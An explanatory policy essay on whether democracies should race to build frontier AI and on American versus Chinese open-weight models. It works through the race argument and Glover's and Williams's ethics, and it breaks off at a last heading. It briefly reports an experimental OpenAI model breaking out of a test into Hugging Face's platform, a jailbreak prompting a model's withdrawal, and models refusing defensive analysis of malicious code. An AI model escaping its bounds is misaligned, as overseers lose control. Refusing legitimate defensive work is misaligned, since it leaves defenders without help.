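# Who should build frontier AI: the case for letting developers in democracies lead, and for American rather than Chinese open-weight models

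## What is being built, by whom, and how it is released

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single frontier model can write computer code, summarize a contract, answer a medical question and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all such models.

Two arguments recur in the policy debate over who should build frontier AI. The first is that somebody will build very capable AI whatever any single developer or government decides, so careful developers in democracies, where laws and courts can reach them, should build it first. The second concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. Many people already use Chinese ones. Supporters of American releases consider these less safe and want the United States to offer its own. Judging either argument takes some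 knowledge of how developers make a model and what they release.

### How developers make a frontier model

Building a frontier model starts with compute, the computing power used to train and run it. The main training run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The need for chips also gives governments something to withhold. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that American export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad) have restricted Chinese developers' access to the most powerful chips since October 2022.

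The developer gathers text, images and other material from across the internet and filters out duplicates and some harmful content. It then trains a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. In pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. The weights contain what the model has learned, and whoever has them can run the model and change it.

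A second round of training, called post-training, makes this base model useful. Developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and they reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can confirm are correct, as in mathematics. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a cheap shortcut at this stage. It requires a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it spreads abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret. Post-training is also where developers do much of the work of alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and where they train it to refuse dangerous requests.

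Refusals are one safeguard against harmful use. Others are outside the weights, in the service around the model, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and bans on abusive users. In June 2026, the American company Anthropic released the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had safeguards that sent queries on some topics to a weaker model. They took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

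### What users of closed and open-weight models can do

People can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls, either by typing into an app or by connecting their own software through an application programming interface (API). Businesses usually pay by the token, a small unit of text. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model remotely. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can watch for misuse, cut off a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards.

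An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone may download. Users can run it on their own machines, keep their data there, study its inner workings, fine-tune it and pass on the altered version. The developer's license sets the terms. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reported that Amazon's license for Ergo permits all of these uses, including commercial ones, subject to an acceptable use policy. The Beijing company Moonshot AI is nearly as permissive with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists two conditions: a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

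Such terms are hard to enforce. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) points out that once the files are released, it is hard to track how people use them or to keep safeguards in place. The developer also cannot recall the copies.

A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro still needs very powerful hardware to run, according to News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters (essentially, weights), which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Users without such hardware can rent access from a host. Amazon's cloud division, for example, offers Ergo alongside Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). A host can filter requests much as the developer of a closed model does, but a customer who dislikes its rules can use the same weights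 elsewhere.

Many people call these models "open source". Hall calls the label imprecise in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, because the developers don't usually publish their training data or code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. The first four levels count as closed, including the one that lets customers fine-tune a model through an API.

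### Country of origin and form of release

Where a developer builds a model and how it releases the model are separate questions, though public debate tends to equate "Chinese" with "open" and "American" with "closed". In the five weeks before December 5, 2026, developers in both countries released both open and closed models.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 9) | Ergo (Amazon, December 1) |
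| Chinese | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, November 16) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, weights out November 4) |

Companies also move between open and closed releases. Alibaba built its international following on open models. Its Qwen team counts more than 460 of them, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. But Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that customers can use the new flagship only through Alibaba's own cloud service and apps, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* had already described this shift in April 2026, when Alibaba and another leading developer, Z.ai, were both launching closed models. It attributes the shift to money, because Chinese developers have far less funding than American ones and giving weights away does not pay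 for chips.

Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025 under pressure from popular open rivals. In the United States, OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed, but in August 2025 it published two smaller open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Amazon's *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* announced them to cloud customers. A rule against open-weight models would therefore cover some of OpenAI's models, while a rule against Chinese models would cover none of them.

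The rows of the table are also less clear-cut than they look. Thorbecke recounts in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that in March 2026 the American coding company Cursor revealed it had built its Composer 2 model partly from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so an American product contains Chinese weights. Anyone who calls a model "Chinese" might mean that a Chinese company trained the original weights, that one sells the finished product, or that the model runs on computers in China. The location of the computers matters a good deal for concerns about customers' data, but the origin of the weights matters more for concerns about what developers trained into the model.

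### The main developers

Three American companies lead: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). All three released new closed flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Their ranking varies by month and by test. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, though Carbon stayed ahead on a test of business workflows. About a week later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), put Astra 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about a twentieth of the cost per task.

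Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Amazon are behind these three in the United States. Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia release open-weight models, and Google releases both open-weight and closed ones. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Nvidia's next open-weight family is on the way.

The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also build capable models. The Decoder, summarizing a Stanford University analysis, counts at least a dozen Chinese institutions working at a high level. Outside the United States and China, the French company Mistral is the most prominent maker of open-weight models.

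The strongest Chinese models trail the strongest American ones by some months, but developers' own tests don't measure the gap reliably. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well a model works on its own at a command line, Moonshot reported 65.7% for its Kimi K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Alibaba's charts for the same test give Kimi K3.1 67.2%, Opus 59.6% and Alibaba's own Qwen4-Max 48.5%. Opus 5.5 is itself less capable than Fable 5.2. Amazon's internal software test places Ergo ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, but behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's current flagship.

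### Three kinds of harm

People who disagree about who should build frontier AI often have different dangers in mind. The most familiar is misuse, in which someone uses a model to run scams, break into computer systems or get help with a biological or chemical weapon. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

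Loss of human control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to the same report, this would require a system with the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an opportunity to do so. Some experts find this implausible, while others think it could result in human extinction. As of February 2026, according to the report, existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. That summer, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The episode fell far short of a permanent loss of control, since Hugging Face was able to investigate the break-in.

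The owners of an AI could also abuse their power. A company's leaders, or a government that commands the company, could use very capable systems to take or keep power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar division of risks in a January 2026 essay covered by Gizmodo, listing "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power". Ordinary safeguards do little against the last of these, because they restrain customers and the owner can lift them. Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos for defensive purposes, and another owner might lift them for worse purposes.

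How a model is released affects each of these dangers differently. Keeping a model closed helps its developer prevent misuse, but it also leaves the technology with a few companies, which the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica questioned in an interview with Hall. Thorbecke also sees open models as a way to counter concentrated power. The effect on loss of control is harder to judge. A developer can switch off a closed model that misbehaves, while nobody can recall every copy of an open one. But far more researchers can examine an open model and find faults that its developer missed.

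### What "less regulated alternative" can refer to

People who want careful developers in democracies to build frontier AI first are comparing them with a less regulated alternative, usually the developers of a rival state. In practice, this means Chinese companies and the Chinese government. Supporters may fear that these companies take less care or that their government would abuse a lead, and these concerns require different evidence. In either case, they propose staying ahead, perhaps with export controls to widen the lead.

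The alternative may also be a less careful American company. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the research nonprofit Far.ai had found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that work across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both are closed models from American companies. An American lead over China does not address such weaknesses, but a domestic safety law could bind careful and careless companies alike.

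The phrase may also refer to unknown users of downloaded weights, who answer to no developer and may live anywhere. Releases from either country add to their number, and the files cannot be recalled if a careful developer later takes the lead. These users' purposes vary and can include defense against attacks. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its platform, it first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

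## The case for building first, premise by premise

Supporters of the case for building first have different rivals in mind, but their reasoning follows the same steps. In full, it has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build frontier AI soon, whoever abstains.
2. Who leads changes how much harm results.
3. Developers in democracies are more careful than their rivals, or easier to regulate.
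4. A leader can turn its lead into safety, or into rules that others follow.
5. Competing for the lead adds less danger than the lead removes.
6. No available agreement would do better.

Conclusion: careful developers in democracies should build frontier AI before anyone else does.

Few supporters state every premise, but each contributes to the argument. The first is that others will build frontier AI anyway, since otherwise a cautious developer could leave it alone. The second is that the harm depends on who leads, which gives that developer a reason to hurry. The third identifies the leader, and the fourth is that this leader will do something useful with its head start. The last two compare building first with other courses of action, because a lead could do some good and still not be worth pursuing. People can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. In *On The Adolescence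 of Technology*, for example, the blogger thezvi agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to Anthropic's commitment to racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct and criticize a narrower argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They say its supporters assume that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it would let a country dominate the world, that a nation's security depends on who gets that power, and that some rival is racing or will race. Their version is about national self-interest, whereas the case for building first concerns harm to everyone, so it also has to show that one leader would be better for the world than another. It does not need to assume that the leader could dominate the world, since a smaller advantage might still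 prevent some harm.

The supporters' reasoning can be illustrated with a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of two parties who cannot trust each other. If both countries hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and score 2, though both would have scored 3 by holding back. This explains how someone can regret a race and still join it. The reasoning depends heavily on the sixth premise, because an agreement that both sides could enforce would give each of them 3.

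### The company version

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. He and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

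The rival in that email was Google, a Western company that owned Demis Hassabis's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Another email from the later lawsuit between Musk and Altman, in The Tech Emails Files, mentions a fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has its own version of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that it would be reckless to rush, but that if Anthropic refused to build AI at all, people would lose AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would end up controlling it. The company's middle way is a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In a follow-up essay two months later, quoted at length in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei explained that the phrase means showing that responsible practices are workable and using market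 pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

If that works, it is a reason to be close to the frontier, since a company far behind would attract fewer recruits and customers. It is a weaker reason to be first. thezvi points out that a company can race to the top from second place, and that competing at the frontier also pushes rivals to go faster.

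The company version is also weakened because a government could require the same precautions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which would leave less need for the most careful of the three to win. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that Western developers can coordinate because a single law can bind them all. He saw no such mechanism between the United States and China, which he said were in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them.

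### The national version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the national argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to give a decisive economic and military advantage and warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

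Altman made the argument in The Washington Post the next month. In *Who will control the future of AI?* (2024), he offered a choice between AI that the United States and its allies develop and share and AI that authoritarian governments use to expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, lists his four proposals: tighter security to protect the lead, far more data centers and power plants, rules for AI exports and foreign investment, and international bodies to set norms. Altman supported the first premise by noting that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. He asserted the sixth, that nothing better is available, without arguing for it.

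That October, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente". In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described how one might work. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, defend one another, and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. Unlike Altman's two-way choice, this plan gives rivals a way to join, and it is one of the more concrete accounts of how a lead in AI could result in rules that others follow.

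The US government has described AI development as a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". But officials may want to win without also wanting to be careful. When Amodei called in September 2026 for pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

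### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, is the most detailed statement of the national version of the case. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and describes three dangers if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) leads or catches up.

Anthropic's first concern is repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, censor and arrest other people, and Anthropic thinks that AI could remove this limit. It cites the facial recognition and biometric databases that Chinese security agencies already use in Xinjiang. Its second concern is military power. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to penetrate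 American infrastructure.

The third danger is a close race. Companies that are nearly tied feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This would be a problem even if both countries had excellent governments. This danger gives Anthropic a reason to want a large lead and to regard a narrow one as dangerous.

Anthropic asks policymakers for three things:

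- Close the gaps in export controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centers, which American law does not prevent because it covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but as of May the Senate had not.
- Punish and deter distillation of American models by Chinese developers.
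- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries come to depend on American chips and models.

In the first scenario, policymakers do all this. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese companies sell to a small group of autocracies. In the second, policymakers do too little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state and economy have adopted them faster, and Chinese data centers with cheap, adequate models are spreading through poorer countries.

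A lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules and repair their defenses. If an American developer released a major new model in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that a country could spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead if its lead was two years, but not if it was three months. Anthropic adds that a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

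A lead that size would be hard to get. In May, Anthropic estimated the actual lead at "at least several months". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts it at six or seven months, rising to 13 or 14 if Chinese developers could no longer follow closely behind American ones. By that estimate, even cutting them off completely would produce a lead only slightly longer than the bottom of Anthropic's range.

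American developers could also gain time and not spend any of it on safety, since none of the three requests obliges them to. A few weeks later, in his June essay, Amodei did ask for such obligations, proposing mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. But Congress could easily pass the export controls without the testing. Neither scenario includes an American system that escapes control, or an American government that uses AI against its own citizens.

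The claim about talks is also open to doubt. After Amodei repeated his call for chip restrictions in September, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the broadcaster that, from Beijing's perspective, it was unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. A large lead may give Washington more leverage but also make Beijing less willing to negotiate.

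### The open-weight version

The open-weight version of the argument became prominent in July 2026, about a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. On July 24, 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to American policymakers. According to NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?*, they wrote that American leadership would depend less on any one frontier model than on an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy. They asked for computing resources for startups and researchers, and urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

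The letter does not mention China, but other supporters do. An opinion article in The Daily Wire, replying to Anthropic's May paper, argues that most businesses want an affordable model they can adapt and don't need the best one. On this view, the real Chinese threat is "good enough" AI that becomes the default around the world. The lead is then measured by share of users, and the first premise becomes that people will download open models whether or not American companies supply them.

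Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the letter's most prominent backer, does not think Chinese models are the danger. He called them excellent and said people should use them, according to The Indian Express' *‘Free AI is great’*. He dismissed the security worries, saying companies can run the models in secure environments. So a person can favor American open-weight models for reasons unrelated to replacing Chinese ones.

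The open-weight version also conflicts with the national version. Anthropic wants to keep powerful American models away from Chinese developers, and an open release makes them available to those developers. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he did not want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release. Both camps agree, though, that it matters whose AI the rest of the world uses, which is why Anthropic also asked for more American exports.

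### Which harms depend on who leads

Some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents agree that it matters who leads. In a September 2026 post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that other companies would develop their models even if he stopped working. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and he stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. His reasoning is very close to the company's own argument for building, with the sides reversed. Whether the leader's identity changes the harm depends on the kind of harm.

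**Repression.** A government can automate its police only with systems it controls, so ownership clearly matters here, but being first matters less. The cameras and databases in Xinjiang did not require the world's best AI, and even in Anthropic's better scenario, China has a model comparable to America's best 2028 model by 2029 or 2030. An American lead could delay automated repression inside China and limit the export of repressive tools to other autocrats, but it would not prevent the Chinese government from using slightly older systems at home.

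The comparison also assumes that the democratic leader would behave well, and Amodei does not take this for granted. In June he warned of drone armies that obey unlawful orders, and of software that infers citizens' private thoughts from data the government can buy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he has named AI companies as the next source of risk after authoritarian states. In a CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. A lead for democracies reduces this danger only if courts, legislatures and voters can restrain whoever holds that lead.

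**Military power.** Military advantage is relative, so who is ahead in AI matters more for war than for any other harm. Amodei compares a nation three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need competitive AI but asks what they should lead in. The United States might have the best model while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained people as well as software. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could let China make up for weaker models. The premise holds for military power, but chatbot rankings are a poor measure of that power.

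**Misuse.** A year-old model may be good enough for a crime, so an American lead does not keep such a model from criminals if a trailing developer releases its weights. The lead can still help defenders by giving them new abilities first. Using Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. The benefit depends on whether defenders finish such repairs before attackers get a similar model, so for misuse, how a model is released can matter more than which country leads.

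Critics press hardest on **loss of control**. If an AI system has goals its developers did not intend and can resist correction, its country of origin offers no protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place this danger first among the catastrophic risks that a race would increase. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that it will obey the state. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark calls the coalition strategy flawed regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

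Amodei replies that some developers build more carefully than others. He wrote in September that projects linked to the CCP "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". In the November follow-up he argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices. If he is right, who leads does affect the risk of losing control of AI, because a careful leader is less likely to produce a misaligned system.

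The developer's care matters most when alignment is difficult but solvable. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's system has a 5% chance of escaping control and a careless developer's has a 20% chance. Choosing the careful developer then lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. If alignment is so hard that the figures are 90% and 95%, or so easy that they are 1% and 2%, the same choice lowers it by only 5 points or 1 point.

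The first premise creates a problem for the reply, because if somebody will build frontier AI whoever abstains, the careless developer will still build its system after the careful one has finished. With the same numbers, and if the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is 24%, which is higher than the 20% risk from the careless developer alone. The careful developer lowers the overall risk only if its lead reduces the rival's risk to below about 16%. It might do this by sharing safety methods, building defenses against rogue systems, or securing an agreement. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. The argument depends on the fourth premise, that the leader can turn its lead into safety.

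The reply also assumes that some developers are more careful than others, which outsiders have to check. The model that broke into Hugging Face's platform came from OpenAI, a leading American developer, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. thezvi agrees that bad practice can make the risks much worse, but says the November essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build very powerful AI safely, or would notice in time if it couldn't.

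### What the speakers stand to gain

Nearly everyone who makes these arguments would profit if governments accepted them. Restrictions on Chinese developers would protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Anthropic filed a draft for its stock market listing in June 2026, the same month as Amodei's essay on democratic leadership, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It has had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Huang said openly that "free AI should be great for chips". None of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights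 letter*.

Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* concludes that executives and officials use the "China threat" to sell an unpopular technology. Some may, but Anthropic has also turned away paying customers. In September 2025 it barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf. Zhang writes that analysts in Beijing study American companies' balance sheets and often miss how sincerely the companies' leaders hold their beliefs.

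A company's financial interest in a policy doesn't show whether the policy is right. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia opposes them, and each would gain from the policy it recommends, but they cannot both be wrong about whether the controls help. Financial interest does affect how far to trust statements that only the company can verify, such as Amodei's assurance that American developers are carefully preventing alignment failures.

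## Whether "someone else will build it" is a good reason

The case for building first starts from a forecast that somebody will build frontier AI soon, no matter who abstains. Supporters also treat this forecast as a moral reason to build, which can mean three things. A developer may think that abstaining would change nothing because others would build the same systems at the same time, that it would only delay those systems, or that it would leave the work to someone worse.

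These claims support different conclusions. If abstaining changes nothing, building does neither harm nor good. If abstaining delays frontier AI, the extra time may be valuable for safety work, though people would also wait longer for AI's benefits. The delay could be longer than the time one company's own work saves, since ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to fall further behind without American models to follow.

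Only the claim that someone worse would build it gives a developer a reason to build, and that contradicts the claim that nothing would change. In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman moved from the second claim to the first within a few lines, since his wish for someone to beat Google made sense only if Google would have done the work worse.

### Glover's bandits

Philosophers examined this kind of excuse long before AI companies used it. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better to drop the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse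 hired killers and torturers, since somebody is always willing to do that work. Yet he judges acts mainly by their consequences, and he finds the excuse hard to refute on that basis.

His best-known example concerns people who say that they make too little difference to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. Each has harmed somebody. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts and a new method. Every bowl holds 100 beans, and each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody. Together they have eaten all 10,000 beans, and the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

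Glover answers with the principle of divisibility, which holds that when harm is a matter of degree, someone who makes a hundredth of the contribution has done a hundredth of the harm, even if nobody could perceive that contribution alone. Each bandit is responsible for taking 100 beans, or one lunch. Elections are different because they have a sharp threshold, so an extra vote for a candidate who has already won adds nothing to the result.

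AI developers resemble the bandits when they all speed up the same process. If ten companies each bring a dangerous ability forward by one month, none of them can dismiss its month as negligible, because together they have taken ten months of preparation from everyone else. The excuse is even weaker for them than for the bandits. Kagan (2011) describes cases in which a large group causes harm although no individual's act seems to make any difference, whatever the others do. A company that trains one of the three best models in the world can hardly claim that its act makes no difference.

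But the bandit example doesn't cover a developer whose rivals would take its place. A bandit who stays home normally saves the villagers 100 beans. If a spare bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, staying home saves none. The weapons scientist is in this position, so divisibility gives him no reason to refuse.

According to Glover, asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't answer the argument either. A full description of what the scientist does has to mention that an equally qualified person would replace him, and the question then comes down to the consequences of his own choice. Ignoring what others will do can lead to dangerous advice. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then face armed rivals alone.

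Glover thinks side effects may give a better reason to refuse. The scientist could look for useful research, whereas his replacement may not care whether his work is useful. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and it lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Some effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer buy it.

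Side effects should be much larger for a leading AI company than for a junior chemist. Glover grants that an obscure scientist with a family to support may influence nobody, but says a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could have enormous influence. When a company with a reputation for caution builds frontier AI, it makes the work more respectable to recruits and investors. Amodei would reply that Anthropic also gains influence by building, because competitors copy its practices. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

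Glover thinks people should accept the excuse if the side effects aren't enough to defeat it. He adds, on the last page, that they should sometimes avoid saying so in print. AI executives have published their versions widely, which matters if the argument becomes more dangerous as more developers believe it.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams's 1973 example is closer to how careful AI developers describe themselves. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but if George refuses, the job will go to another candidate,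 who has no scruples and would work with more zeal.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, seems to have to tell George to accept, because his family would benefit and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this left out something important about George, and Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) separates two complaints. The first is that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what others do, so George has to answer for the zealous chemist's research as well as his own. The second is that it threatens his integrity, because he must drop his deepest commitments whenever another person's plans change which act would do the most good.

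Glover's 1975 essay includes a consequentialist reply. He agrees that feelings of revulsion are part of a person's morality, but says people can overrule some of them and remain themselves. Someone who recoils from animal experiments may think about their medical value and decide that the reaction was excessive. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning, but has good reason to ignore the feeling.

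Glover also objects to keeping one's hands clean when other people suffer for it. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a visiting foreigner shoots one. Glover could admire a man who couldn't bring himself to do it and still think his decision wrong. He has no such sympathy for a man who has read Williams and refuses in order to preserve his integrity.

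If Glover is right, a developer that could keep dangerous AI out of worse hands shouldn't refuse merely to stay uninvolved. George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking the only job, but a developer can't shut out its rivals by building frontier AI. Anthropic may take customers and researchers from xAI or DeepSeek, but both can go on building, and Anthropic's success may draw new money into the field.

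George can also delay the weapons by doing just enough work to keep his post. A company that wants to lead can't do the same, because it has to work about as fast as the zealous candidate would. Glover worries that someone who works slowly on purpose, deceiving an employer every day, may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere. A company that keeps relaxing its rules to match a rival risks weakening its own standards in a similar way.

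The comparison is unfair to developers in one respect. George thinks chemical weapons are bad, whereas Amodei expects AI to do a great deal of good. Those benefits could justify building AI even if nobody else were going to, but that is a separate reason from "someone else will build it."

### When every developer reasons the same way

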